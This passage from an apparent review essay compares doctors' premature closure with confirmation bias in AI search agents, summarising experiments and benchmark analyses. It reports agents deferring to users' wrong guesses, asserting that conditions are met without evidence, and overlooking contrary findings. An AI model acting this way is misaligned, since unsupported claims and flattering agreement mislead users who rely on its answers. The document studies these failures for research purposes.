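Another study in the review shows more directly why a comparison might work better than a warning. It tested practising doctors on cases that contained a misleading detail. Warning them to watch for such details had no effect on their accuracy, but telling them to take the misleading detail out and reconsider the diagnosis improved it significantly. The warned doctors still had to work out which detail was misleading, which a doctor who has been misled usually cannot do. The other instructions avoided this problem, but only because someone already knew which detail to remove. In practice, a doctor could remove each important finding in turn and check whether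 the diagnosis still held.

Instructions to consider alternatives had mixed results. They improved accuracy in two studies of residents that Lambe and colleagues reviewed, but the similar prompt in the Berlin experiment did not help students. Residents know more diseases than students, so they presumably think of better alternatives. Vaguer instructions, such as to think analytically or to go by first impressions, did worse. In five of seven studies that compared such instructions, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

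### Early suggestions and second opinions

If an early diagnosis distorts how a doctor interprets later findings, it makes sense to suggest alternatives before the doctor settles on a diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues tested this in two randomised trials published in 2015, one with general practitioners diagnosing computer-simulated patients and the other with family physicians in Greece. Early suggestions improved accuracy in both. Kämmer and colleagues conclude from this work that alternatives seem to help only when doctors consider them early.

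Timing could matter for two reasons. First, a doctor who has several diagnoses in mind from the start can ask questions that distinguish between them. If the alternatives come up only at the end, the doctor can only reinterpret the answers already collected. Kämmer and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners who generated several hypotheses early asked their patients more questions. Second, the doctor may already be confident in a diagnosis by the time others are suggested.

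Early suggestions are risky because a wrong one can itself become the misleading first impression. For example, according to Kämmer and colleagues, correct computer readings of ECGs improve the accuracy of internists who see them, but incorrect readings may lower it. A list of several possibilities is probably safer than a single suggestion because it doesn't steer the doctor toward one diagnosis.

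Another approach is to have a second person review the case. In radiology, a second reader can examine the same image, which helps to the extent that the two readers miss different things. Suppose each misses 20% of abnormalities. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% are missed by both, but if they miss the same faint abnormalities, the second reader adds nothing. Two readers may also raise more false alarms than one, unless someone settles their disagreements.

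Satisfaction of search could make two readers more likely to miss the same abnormality. If an image contains an obvious nodule, both will probably find it, which could lead both to miss a second abnormality. Telling the second reader about the nodule and asking only for other abnormalities might work better, though the nodule could still distract them. Independence seems to help with diagnosis more generally. Kämmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining medical students' independent decisions improved their diagnoses.

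### How strong is the contrast?

The newest meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), covers 29 controlled experiments on tools that doctors could use while working. Without the three experiments that trained people with the tool beforehand, the average effect size was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, as assumed earlier, the average person with a tool did better than about 58% of people without one.

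The meta-analysis found no significant differences between subgroups of studies and could not identify anything that made a tool work better. This is evidence against a sharp division between general and content-specific remedies. The two kinds may still differ in effectiveness, because a comparison between small groups of varied studies can easily miss a real difference.

Reviewers also classify the remedies differently. Lambe and colleagues describe two Canadian studies as tests of a "general diagnostic checklist". These are apparently the same cardiology studies that other writers cite as evidence for checklists of specific heart findings. If reviewers disagree about which checklists are general, comparing the averages for general and specific checklists is not very informative.

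The direct comparisons are more informative because they use the same cases and similar participants. In the Berlin and Japanese studies, lists of diagnoses helped more than general advice, although in Berlin this was true only when the list contained the correct diagnosis. In the ECG trial with 61 trainees, neither type helped. These experiments suggest only that a remedy is most likely to work if it supplies what the doctor is missing, which may be a diagnosis they have not thought of or a comparison they have not made.

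General advice cannot help doctors who don't know they are wrong, or who suspect it but have no better diagnosis in mind. This fits the view of Al Essa and colleagues that missing knowledge makes doctors vulnerable to misleading findings. It also fits with reflection helping residents, who often know the relevant facts but have not applied them to the case.

Case difficulty also matters, because a doctor who already has the right answer cannot gain from a remedy. In the Japanese experiment and one of the reflection studies, the remedies helped only on the harder cases. But Kämmer and colleagues found that lists containing the right diagnosis helped on both easy and hard cases. Reflection is unlikely to help if a case is hard because the doctor has never learned about the disease, as was probably true of some of the Berlin cases.

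### Time, false confidence and lost right answers

The most predictable drawback of checklists is the time they take. In Berlin, the lists added between 53 and 81 seconds to cases that otherwise took about three minutes, and the delay was longest when the list omitted the right diagnosis. This could be a serious problem in an emergency department if doctors used a list for every patient.

A common worry about these remedies is that they lead to extra tests, because a doctor who considers more diseases may feel obliged to rule them out. There is little sign of this in the trials, but most of them used written or simulated cases, in which an unnecessary test costs nothing and harms nobody.

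A remedy can also make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. Berlin students whose list omitted the right diagnosis were right slightly less often than students with no list or prompt, but their average confidence in their answers was higher, at 68 out of 100 compared with 59. Considering many alternatives can feel like a thorough check even if the right one is not among them, and a doctor who feels the check was thorough may be slower to reconsider when the patient fails to improve.

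Finally, reconsideration can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This probably happened on the easy cases in Japan. In the ECG trial, the less experienced trainees averaged 1.92 errors in the readings they later changed and 2.06 after the changes, a difference that could be due to chance. If 90% of first answers are right, the share of wrong answers a remedy corrects must be nine times the share of right answers it spoils to keep accuracy the same.

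### Trials with real patients

*Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, an overview from 2025, notes that researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations. One of the few randomised trials to measure errors in real patients involved 14 physicians and 100 patients in an emergency department and a walk-in clinic at the University of Iowa. After examining a patient, half of the physicians read aloud a card listing possible causes of the main symptom, usually with the patient present. The cards listed 22 diagnoses on average and marked those that were dangerous or commonly missed. The researchers checked the diagnoses a month later using medical records and phone calls.

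The average error rate was 11.2% for physicians with the cards and 17.8% for those without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). In the emergency department alone, the rates were 19% and 45%, and the difference was statistically significant. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and it involved only five physicians.

Reading the card also changed just one of the 53 diagnoses from wrong to right, so reading it cannot explain a difference as large as the one in the emergency department. Physicians who knew they would have to read a card may have thought harder beforehand. They already had 4.3 diagnoses in mind before reading it, compared with 3.4 for the other physicians, and they had 6.5 afterwards. The cards did little harm. They took 80 seconds on average, prompted one extra test, and never led a physician to abandon a right diagnosis.

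Measuring errors in real patients was difficult. The researchers could not reach ten patients and assumed that their diagnoses were right. Eight of the ten were in the group without cards, so the assumption may have hidden some of that group's errors. The researchers also counted a cold that turned into a bacterial sinus infection as an error, although the first diagnosis may have been correct at the time.

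Other clinical studies have measured outcomes that are easier to observe. Lambe and colleagues describe a study of checklist use during hospital shifts that recorded how many diagnoses physicians considered and what resources they used. It found only a non-significant trend towards considering more diagnoses. *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* describes a pilot in which clinicians received 135 alerts asking them to pause and reconsider a diagnosis. They responded to 61% of the alerts, and 13% led to new actions. These figures do not show whether the pauses prevented any errors.

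*Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reports a much more striking result, a 77% reduction in diagnostic errors after a continuing education programme for primary care physicians and neurosurgeons. The programme taught specific content and gave physicians a standard questionnaire to use. The result is consistent with experiments in which content worked better, but a single programme is weak evidence, particularly if other things changed while it was running.

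Larger trials would be expensive. The Iowa researchers calculated that they would need 230 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%. By the same method, detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,750 patients per group.

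## Experiments that plant a wrong lead in an agent's search

Researchers can plant a misleading finding in an agent's search much as they do in a doctor's case. They can control the experiment better with an agent because it can attempt the same question with and without the wrong lead and remember nothing in between, while a doctor would remember the case. In these experiments, wrong leads lowered the accuracy of many models but not all, and the models lost the contrary evidence at different stages.

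### An invented world

Xiao and Yu (November 2026) built 1,000 small collections of documents, which they call worlds. A program invents the names, dates and relationships in each world, so no model can have memorised the answer, and the researchers know which answer each document supports. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. The agent can search by keyword and open documents, using a fixed number of tool calls.

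One world asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer:

1. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation.
2. Dagny Hollman led that delegation and served as curator.
3. Hollman left Halcyon in 1951 and set up a new organisation in Harrowgate.
4. Cobalt Laboratories opened in Harrowgate in 1951, with Hollman as founding director.

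The answer is therefore Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents leads from the organising committee to a person, Ilsa Kalvane, and a company, Meridian Analytics, but never connects to the curator. An agent that starts with the committee has to give up that route and try another.

The ten models were Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol; and Qwen3-Next, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 from Chinese companies. Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next date from 2025 and the rest from 2026, though Anthropic and OpenAI now have newer models.

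### A record of failed work

In the Norwick world experiment, the agent started with a record of ten searches it had supposedly already made. In one version, these searches followed the dead end, beginning with the organising committee and then Kalvane's biography. In a control version of the same length, they were about unrelated people and organisations. The agent could then make 12 calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted a change of strategy if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

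Qwen3-Next changed strategy in every run when it had no earlier record, in 87% of runs after the neutral record, and in 23.5% after the dead-end record. Two dead-end searches were enough to cause a large drop. In seven other models, the dead-end record lowered this rate by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the neutral record. MiniMax M2.5 always changed strategy. The experiment excluded Fable 5 because its safety system blocks invented records of tool use.

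Xiao and Yu call this effect *sunk cost*, after the human tendency to persist with a failing project because of what one has already invested in it. But they also told the agent that the same failed work was either its own or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in any model. An agent protecting its own investment should have persisted more when the work was described as its own. A simpler explanation is that anything in the search record influences the next query, regardless of who put it there.

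Persisting was sometimes reasonable, because an organising committee is a sensible place to look for a curator and the neutral record contained no promising lead. In a further test, the agents did all the searching themselves, but the first five searches returned results that favoured the dead end. Many runs ended before a sixth search. In the runs that included one, nine of the ten models changed strategy at least 77% of the time. Agents could usually leave a dead end if they kept searching, so the greater danger may be that they answer or run out of calls first.

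### Which document comes first

The Stellenbrook Symposium example comes from an experiment on the order of search results. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right director, one supporting the wrong director and one irrelevant document. Only the order of the two supporting documents changed. The agent had three calls.

Putting the wrong document first made nine models choose the wrong answer more often, by between 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The result for Fable 5 is unusable because many of its responses were empty. Depending on what those responses would have been, the effect on this model could range from an 8.5-point decrease to a 28.5-point increase.

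Xiao and Yu also gave the models all the relevant documents at once instead of having them search. The order then had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models, and a 7.5-point effect in Qwen3-Next. The models also had different evidence in the two conditions, so this result doesn't establish that searching makes them more suggestible. The full set contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so a model could side with the majority. An agent that spent its three calls on one search and two openings saw only one document for each answer. In the Stellenbrook world, the document for the wrong answer is the symposium's own bulletin and the one for the right answer is a set of recollections, so a careful reader might prefer the wrong answer.

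The experiment therefore shows that order can determine the choice between evenly matched sources, but not that it overrides better evidence. The effect of order matters because a document's rank in a search is weak evidence of whether it is true.

A sensible response to a tie is to report that the sources conflict. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of runs and Opus 5 in 3%. Declining counted as not choosing the wrong answer, so the effects of document order on the two models are hard to compare. When the wrong document came first, GLM-5 named a director in about 17 of 198 runs, and in nearly all of those 17 it named the wrong one. Its overall effect was small more because it rarely chose an answer than because it resisted the influence of order.

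Opus 5 came closest to premature closure. When the wrong document came first, it opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs, and it never chose the wrong answer in those 58. In the other 142 runs, it chose the wrong answer 43% of the time, or 37% after Xiao and Yu removed some grading errors. MiniMax M2.5, by contrast, opened the right document in 181 runs and still chose the wrong answer in 66% of them, so opening it more often would not have helped much.

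### A wrong guess from the user

The third experiment most closely resembles a doctor's early wrong diagnosis. In one world, the user asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, says they believe it was Maren Corvane but are not sure, and asks the agent to check. The right answer is Dagny Vantiel. Three documents support each person, but the ones for Vantiel are firsthand records from the time, and the ones for Corvane are later. The agent has eight calls, enough to look at the evidence for both.

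The wrong guess had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The order of results had affected all three, by 15 to 26 points. The documents in this experiment gave them a basis for choosing, which may explain the difference. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because its responses were missing much more often in some conditions than in others. The other six models lost accuracy, as the table shows. The middle three columns are in percentage points, and "contrary evidence" means a document supporting the right answer.

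| Model | Accuracy lost | Drop in runs that retrieved contrary evidence | Drop in runs that opened it | Chose the wrong person after opening it (no guess / wrong guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% / 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% / 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% / 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% / 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% / 25% |
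| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% / 18% |

The two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, mostly failed to retrieve the contrary evidence. When the user offered a wrong guess, the share of queries containing the guessed name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. A keyword search for "Corvane" favours documents that mention Corvane, which is how the agent in the rabbi case missed Feldman. When either model opened a document supporting the right answer, it rarely accepted the user's guess.

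Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the contrary evidence but did not open it. The share of runs in which it opened a document containing such evidence fell from 58% to 25.5%.

Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 retrieved the evidence as often as before and opened it nearly as often, but then chose the wrong person more often. They resemble the family physicians who opened as many findings as their colleagues but interpreted them in favour of their first diagnosis. Xiao and Yu put a model in this group if its accuracy fell but neither its rate of retrieving the evidence nor its rate of opening it fell by 20 points or more. The stages do not separate fully, since MiniMax M2.5 also opened the evidence somewhat less often.

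These stages depend partly on the search tool. Without a guess, five of the models each retrieved contrary evidence in exactly 151 of the 200 worlds. This suggests that the tool's ranking determined what they found more than their choice of queries did. The GPT-5.6 models might have missed less contrary evidence with a tool that matches meanings instead of words, although a query that names Corvane would probably still favour pages about Corvane.

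Document length also matters, because a nine-word snippet shows about half of a typical document here. An agent that did not open a document may still have known what it contained. Pages on the open web can run to thousands of words, so an agent that did not open one would usually miss much more.

### Deference to the user

The wrong guess came from a user, so the agents could have lost accuracy because they treated the user as reliable or tended to agree with them, rather than because they favour a hypothesis that has already been raised. In some runs the same agents received correct guesses, which raised accuracy by between 2 and 30.5 points. GPT-5.6 Luna gained the most from correct guesses and lost the most from wrong ones, so it seems to search for whatever the user suggests.

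This habit is not necessarily foolish, because a user's guess is a kind of evidence. If a proportion p of guesses are right, Luna is more accurate with guesses than without them when

30.5p > 43.5(1 − p)

which is true if p is above about 0.59. People who ask an agent to check something may well be right that often. But an agent that looked for evidence on both sides could keep most of the benefit of the correct guesses and lose less from the wrong ones.

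Xiao and Yu tried to separate the effect of having an early hypothesis from the effect of getting it from the user by asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of user guesses, ranging from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.5. Only the gain, in GLM-5, was statistically detectable. This fits the view that deference to the user explains part of the damage from user guesses.

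This is a weak test, however, because an agent asked about an invented book has no basis for a guess, and any name it came up with would be unlikely to match a candidate in the documents. A doctor's first diagnosis usually has some support, as did the rabbi agent's belief in Fuchs. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent becomes attached to a plausible answer it found itself.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* describes a better test, using real questions that the model has already answered wrongly from memory. The researchers put the wrong answer back into the conversation, either as a confident statement from the assistant or as a claim that a user is certain of and asks the model to confirm. In one part of the study, the models had no search tools but received passages containing the right answer.

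Nemotron 3 Nano answered 73% of these questions correctly with no suggested answer. Its accuracy fell to 57% when the assistant had stated a wrong answer and to 40% when the user had. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 95%, 93% and 82%. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 lost at most 3.5 points in either condition. Nemotron's 16-point loss after the assistant's statement shows that a wrong answer can reduce accuracy even when it doesn't come from the user. The larger losses after the user's claim could reflect deference, but the user's wording was also more forceful and asked for confirmation, so the results don't show how much the speaker mattered.

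gpt-oss-120b answered 67 questions correctly without a suggestion but not after the user's claim. It declined to answer 34 of these and gave the user's answer to only 19. Counting only agreement with the user would therefore miss 48 of the 67.

### Wrong guesses on harder questions

The same study gave two of the models search tools and a much larger collection of about 100,000 documents. A tentative wrong guess raised the share of runs ending in that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, but accuracy changed little, from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. These questions were hard enough that the agents usually failed anyway, so the guess mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. Xiao and Yu's worlds are much easier, so a wrong guess there can replace more correct answers.

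The wrong guess did not make Qwen3.5 or Nemotron retrieve the right page less often. This differs from the GPT-5.6 results, perhaps because the models were different or because this search tool matched meanings instead of keywords. Qwen3.5 adopted the guess in ten runs. It had retrieved the right page in eight of them but opened it in only three. Nemotron adopted the guess in 21 runs and had not retrieved the right page in any of them.

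In another test, the researchers placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a source with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs, and the results were about the same with or without a wrong guess. This suggests that confirmation bias doesn't explain every unopened document, although the percentages are rough because each model was tested on only 25 or 26 questions.

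Nemotron also sometimes made the opposite mistake to premature closure. In 19 of the 51 runs where the researchers gave it the decisive passages at the start, it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer.

### Wason's students

A search agent chooses its own queries, so how it tests an idea matters as well as how it reads the results. The number-rule task isolates the choice of tests. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. The students could test as many sets of three numbers as they liked, writing down a reason for each, and were asked to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

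Six students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. A typical student tested 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and announced that each number was two more than the last. Students whose first rule was wrong had made an average of 3.7 tests before announcing it, compared with 8.0 for those who were right. But the kind of test probably mattered more than the number, because a student who tested only numbers that went up by two would never have discovered the mistake.

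Wason calculated the ratio of tests that contradicted a student's stated reasons to tests that agreed with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for students who were right the first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong. Some students found it hard to give up a rule even after hearing that it was wrong, and three announced the same rule again in different words, apparently thinking it was new. But 10 of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule got the next one right, so being told of a mistake was often enough to change how they tested.

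### Number rules for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the task for language models in April 2026. Each of their 80 games starts with three numbers that fit at least four possible rules. For example, the numbers −9, 55, −71 fit "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The model states its best guess at the rule, proposes a new set of numbers, and learns whether that set fits the actual rule. It does this 45 times and succeeds if any of its guesses is right.

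The 11 models include three Qwen3 models, each counted twice, once with *thinking mode* (in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers) and once without. The others are GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, QwQ-32B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not describe current models.

Success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models ran more tests that agreed with their current guess than contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. That correlation includes runs in which the researchers told the models to look for counterexamples, but the runs without that instruction show the same tendency.

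GPT-4o gained little from testing because it tested badly. It found the rule in nine of the 80 games, each time with its first guess, before it had tested anything. In the other 71 games, it did not find the rule in 45 rounds of testing.

These ratios are not directly comparable with Wason's because Jhaveri and colleagues compare each test only with the rule the model has just stated, while Wason compared each test with all the reasons the student had given so far. For example, one student tried 6, 4, 2 to test "even numbers decreasing in twos". The newer method would count this test as agreement because it fits that rule, but Wason's counts it as a contradiction because it conflicts with the student's earlier idea of increasing numbers. The figures therefore don't show that the best students were nearly three times as willing as Gemini 2.5 Pro to challenge their own ideas.

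Thinking mode gave the most surprising result:

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

All three models found more rules when they could think, but a smaller share of their tests contradicted their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from reduced confirmation bias. The models wrote about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) per turn with thinking and seven or eight without it, and thinking probably helped them draw better guesses from the results they had. If the same is true of search agents, longer reasoning may improve an agent's answers without making it look for evidence against them.

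The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias. This is because, as Klayman and Ha showed, a test that agrees with a wrong guess can still refute it, unless the hidden rule is broader than the guess. The models with thinking struggled most with rules about signs, such as "all positive", which are fairly broad. Five of the six found the sign rules in at most 27% of games, but found rules about number properties, such as "all prime", in 48% to 76%.

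### Newer models and the choice of when to guess

The models in that experiment had to play all 45 rounds, so the results cannot show whether they would have stopped too early. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) let models decide when to guess, within a limit of 20 turns. The models received three items, such as a bat, a bird and a tarsier, and had to work out the intended category, which was always broader than the items suggested. In this example it was "animal", although all three are vertebrates. A model whose hypothesis is "vertebrate" and that tests only other vertebrates will always get the answer "yes", so it has to test something like an insect to find out that the category is broader.

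Of the 12 models, which included some newer ones, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the category in 75 of 100 games. Only 27% of its tests agreed with its current guess, compared with 66% to 82% for models that do not reason before answering. Across the 12 models, those with a larger share of agreeing tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78).

The stronger reasoning models in this study tested their ideas more severely, which seems to conflict with the thinking-mode result. But Jhaveri and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same model, while Bertolazzi and colleagues compared models that also differ in size and training. The newer models may have learned during training to test outside their current guess, in which case the extra reasoning would not be the cause. The smallest reasoning models did badly, and GPT-5-Nano found the category in only 12% of games.

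Neither task is a full test of premature closure. In the category game, a wrong guess used up only one turn and the model could then continue, so it lost little by guessing early to test an idea. Every test also got an immediate answer, which was usually correct. A search agent can normally submit only one final answer, and its queries may return nothing relevant or pages that are wrong.

Two models, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, were tested in both the category game and Xiao and Yu's experiments. GLM-5 found the category in 58% of games and MiniMax M2.5 in 35%, but in Xiao and Yu's experiments a user's wrong guess reduced their accuracy by almost the same amount, 21.2 and 21.5 points. Two models are too few for a firm conclusion, but an agent that is good at testing its own ideas may still give too much weight to someone else's.

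## What agents' search records show

Search records from ordinary runs show how often agents stop too early when researchers haven't chosen questions and documents to mislead them, as they did in the experiments with planted leads. In the most detailed analysis, by Ko and colleagues, agents left conditions unchecked far more often than they ignored evidence against their answers. Studies of agents that diagnose computer faults mostly found the same pattern. A study of scientific agents found that they ignored evidence much more often, but it defined ignoring evidence more broadly.

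### Four failures

Ko and colleagues took 215 questions from five existing benchmarks, nearly half of them from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. Each question has at least three conditions that an agent can check separately, like the two congregations in the rabbi case. As in the rabbi case, the evaluator, an OpenAI model called gpt-oss-120b, marks each condition as satisfied, refuted or unknown for every candidate answer. It also notes whether the agent's written reasoning accepts the condition, rejects it or never mentions it. Comparing the two columns reveals four kinds of failure:

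| Failure | What the search results show | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Nothing either way | Claims that the condition is met |
| Overlooked refutation | The condition is not met | Does not reject the answer on that ground |
| Premature exit | Nothing either way | Answers without ever addressing the condition |
| Stagnation | Nothing either way on at least one condition | Makes no progress in its last three turns, then answers |

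The paper illustrates all four failures with a single run in which an agent has to name a singer. The first search finds evidence that Drake, Justin Bieber and The Weeknd meet the first condition. The agent takes Drake as its working answer and never seriously considers the other two. It writes that Drake meets the second condition, although no result shows this (a bare assertion). A later result shows that Drake fails the third condition, but the agent does not mention it (an overlooked refutation). The agent never addresses the fourth condition (a premature exit). It also repeats searches that return nothing new (stagnation).

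Bare assertion and premature exit involve the same lack of evidence. They differ only in whether the agent wrote something about the condition, so an agent could move from premature exit to bare assertion by writing more, without searching any better.

None of the four failure categories directly describes the agent's main mistake in the rabbi case, which was that it stopped looking for other rabbis. The evaluator's table instead lists an overlooked refutation, based on the doubtful evidence about a job in Florida.

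### Missing evidence and ignored evidence

The most accurate agent was Tongyi DeepResearch, which its developers trained specifically for long web searches. The table compares it with two general-purpose models running in the ordinary ReAct loop. All figures are shares of the 215 questions.

| Agent | Correct | Underverified | Correct but underverified | Premature exit | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
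| Tongyi DeepResearch | 57% | 52% | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 63% | 8% | 55% | 34% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | 39% | 76% | 22% | 60% | 56% |

With gpt-oss-120b, 60% of runs ended in a premature exit and 10% contained an overlooked refutation, so evidence was missing about six times as often as it was ignored. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because an agent can only overlook a refutation it has retrieved, and an agent that searches badly will retrieve few.

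A wrong answer fails at least one of the question's conditions, and no accurate source can show that it meets that condition. So in the 54% of runs where gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong, underverified answer, the condition that would have exposed the mistake was probably among those it had not verified. The records do not show whether another search would have found evidence of the mistake.

Underverified answers were also wrong more often. In the paper's figures, gpt-oss-120b was right in 29% of its underverified answers and 71% of its verified ones, and Tongyi DeepResearch in 37% and 79%. The true gap may be larger, because the answer key was incomplete. Ko and colleagues reviewed 37 verified answers from a version of the agent with a running ledger, all of which the grader had marked wrong, and concluded that 24 were right. But hard questions probably make an agent more likely both to leave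 conditions unverified and to answer wrongly, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy would improve with more checking.

The agents usually stopped before they ran out of turns. Runs with gpt-oss-120b lasted 44 turns on average, out of a possible 100. The agents also usually went beyond the first name they found, taking up a new candidate about once every four turns, or roughly ten per run. This is an average, so many runs could have resembled the rabbi case, but the typical agent seems to have moved between candidates without checking any of them fully.

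The larger of the two gpt-oss models was slightly more accurate, but it gave correct answers with full evidence on fewer questions (17%, compared with 28% for the smaller model). Its advantage came entirely from correct answers that were underverified. The larger model may have retained more facts from training and so needed to look up less, but the evaluator counts only what an agent retrieved. Some "underverified" answers may therefore rest on sound knowledge, just as an experienced doctor may not look up a fact that a student would need to check. They would still be inadequate for a user who wants to see the evidence.

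### What stronger training changed

Ko and colleagues compared three agents trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Premature exits and bare assertions became less common from the weakest agent (Search-R1) to the strongest (Tongyi DeepResearch), but overlooked refutations became more common and stagnation persisted.

Tongyi DeepResearch had fewer premature exits than the untrained ReAct agent on gpt-oss-20b (33% against 55%) but more bare assertions (20% against 7%). Ko and colleagues suggest that trained agents search for longer and so address more conditions, but still answer without enough evidence. Search length alone probably doesn't explain these differences, since Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 48 turns and the ReAct agent 41. Training may have taught the agent to mention every condition but not to find evidence for each one.

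They do not explain why overlooked refutations increased, but one possibility is that better searchers find more refutations. If training doubles the number of refutations an agent retrieves, and the agent still overlooks half of them, it will overlook twice as many as before despite being no less attentive. To tell whether training made agents less attentive, researchers would need to know what share of the retrieved refutations each agent overlooked.

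The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because the three agents also differ in model size, from 7 billion to 30 billion parameters, and in tools. Search-R1 could only search, while the other two could also open pages, which gives an agent more opportunities to find a contradiction.

### Diagnosing faults in cloud systems

Large websites run on many small programs, called services, spread over many machines. A fault in one service often causes errors in others, so engineers have to work back from the symptoms to the cause. Finding the cause is more like a doctor's task than looking up a rabbi is, because different faults can produce the same symptoms and each check takes time.

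*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) tested six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on such faults. Each model received a set of alerts and returned three possible causes in order of likelihood. Some ran in a ReAct loop, some wrote a plan first, and some answered in one pass without tools. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the resulting records for 16 kinds of reasoning failure.

One of these failures is "anchoring / premature commitment", which here is close to premature closure. It means that the model settled early on one hypothesis and failed to list or explore other plausible ones. GPT-5 applied this label to 24% of the ReAct records and 18% of the records that began with a plan. It applied it to only 4% of the one-pass records, but its instructions allowed the label only if the model had an opportunity to explore.

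Ignoring contradictions was less common. GPT-5 found that the model kept a claim despite later evidence against it in 5% of the ReAct records and 13% of the records with a plan. The ReAct figures resemble the pattern in web search, where agents failed to look for evidence more often than they ignored what they found. With a plan, the two problems were nearly equally common.

Models that committed early were right at least 15 percentage points less often than those that did not, whether the researchers scored the faulty component, the type of fault or both. Early commitment was one of the four failures most strongly linked to wrong answers. There are three reasons to doubt that it caused all of this difference:

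- The researchers counted a record as correct if any of the three proposed causes was right. A model with few plausible alternatives has worse second and third guesses, so it would do worse on this measure even if its first guess was just as good.
- The judge's instructions call the correct answer "context only", which suggests that GPT-5 could see it. As the experiments on physicians' judgements showed, knowing that a case ended badly makes people find more bias in it, and a model might do the same.
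- Weaker models may both explore less and diagnose less accurately. Even the best model named the right component and fault type among its three guesses in only 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other.

### Right answers on incomplete evidence

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of relying on a model judge. They caused 754 faults in two real test systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and saved what each diagnostic tool would return, so every agent could investigate the same incident. For each fault, annotators listed the facts an investigator would need to establish, along with alternative ways of establishing them. Two experienced auditors checked every list, and a third person settled disagreements. A program can then check whether an agent's tool calls returned these facts.

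In one fault, for example, the shop's currency service receives no traffic because the system is looking for programs with a label that the right ones lack. The agent must establish that the service has no working destinations. It must also either look up the required label and the actual labels separately, or open a configuration file that contains both. If M₁ is the missing destinations, M₂ and M₃ are the two labels and M₄ is the file, the evidence is complete when

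M₁ and [M₄ or (M₂ and M₃)]

is true. An agent that finds only the required label can guess that the actual label is different, but has not checked.

GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 68% of the faults in each system, but gathered complete evidence for only 39% in the shop and 40% in the ticket service. The table combines the two results using the paper's reported rates.

| GPT-5's investigations | Online shop | Ticket service |
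|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence, right diagnosis | 35% | 39% |
| Complete evidence, wrong diagnosis | 4% | 2% |
| Incomplete evidence, right diagnosis | 33% | 29% |
| Incomplete evidence, wrong diagnosis | 28% | 31% |

GPT-5 was right at least 90% of the time when it gathered all the necessary evidence, and about half of the time when it did not. It used an average of six or seven of the 20 steps allowed, and Wang and colleagues had confirmed that the tools could return every necessary fact. The cases with incomplete evidence therefore come close to premature closure in the strict sense. Since about half of the answers in those cases were wrong, another check would usually have been worthwhile.

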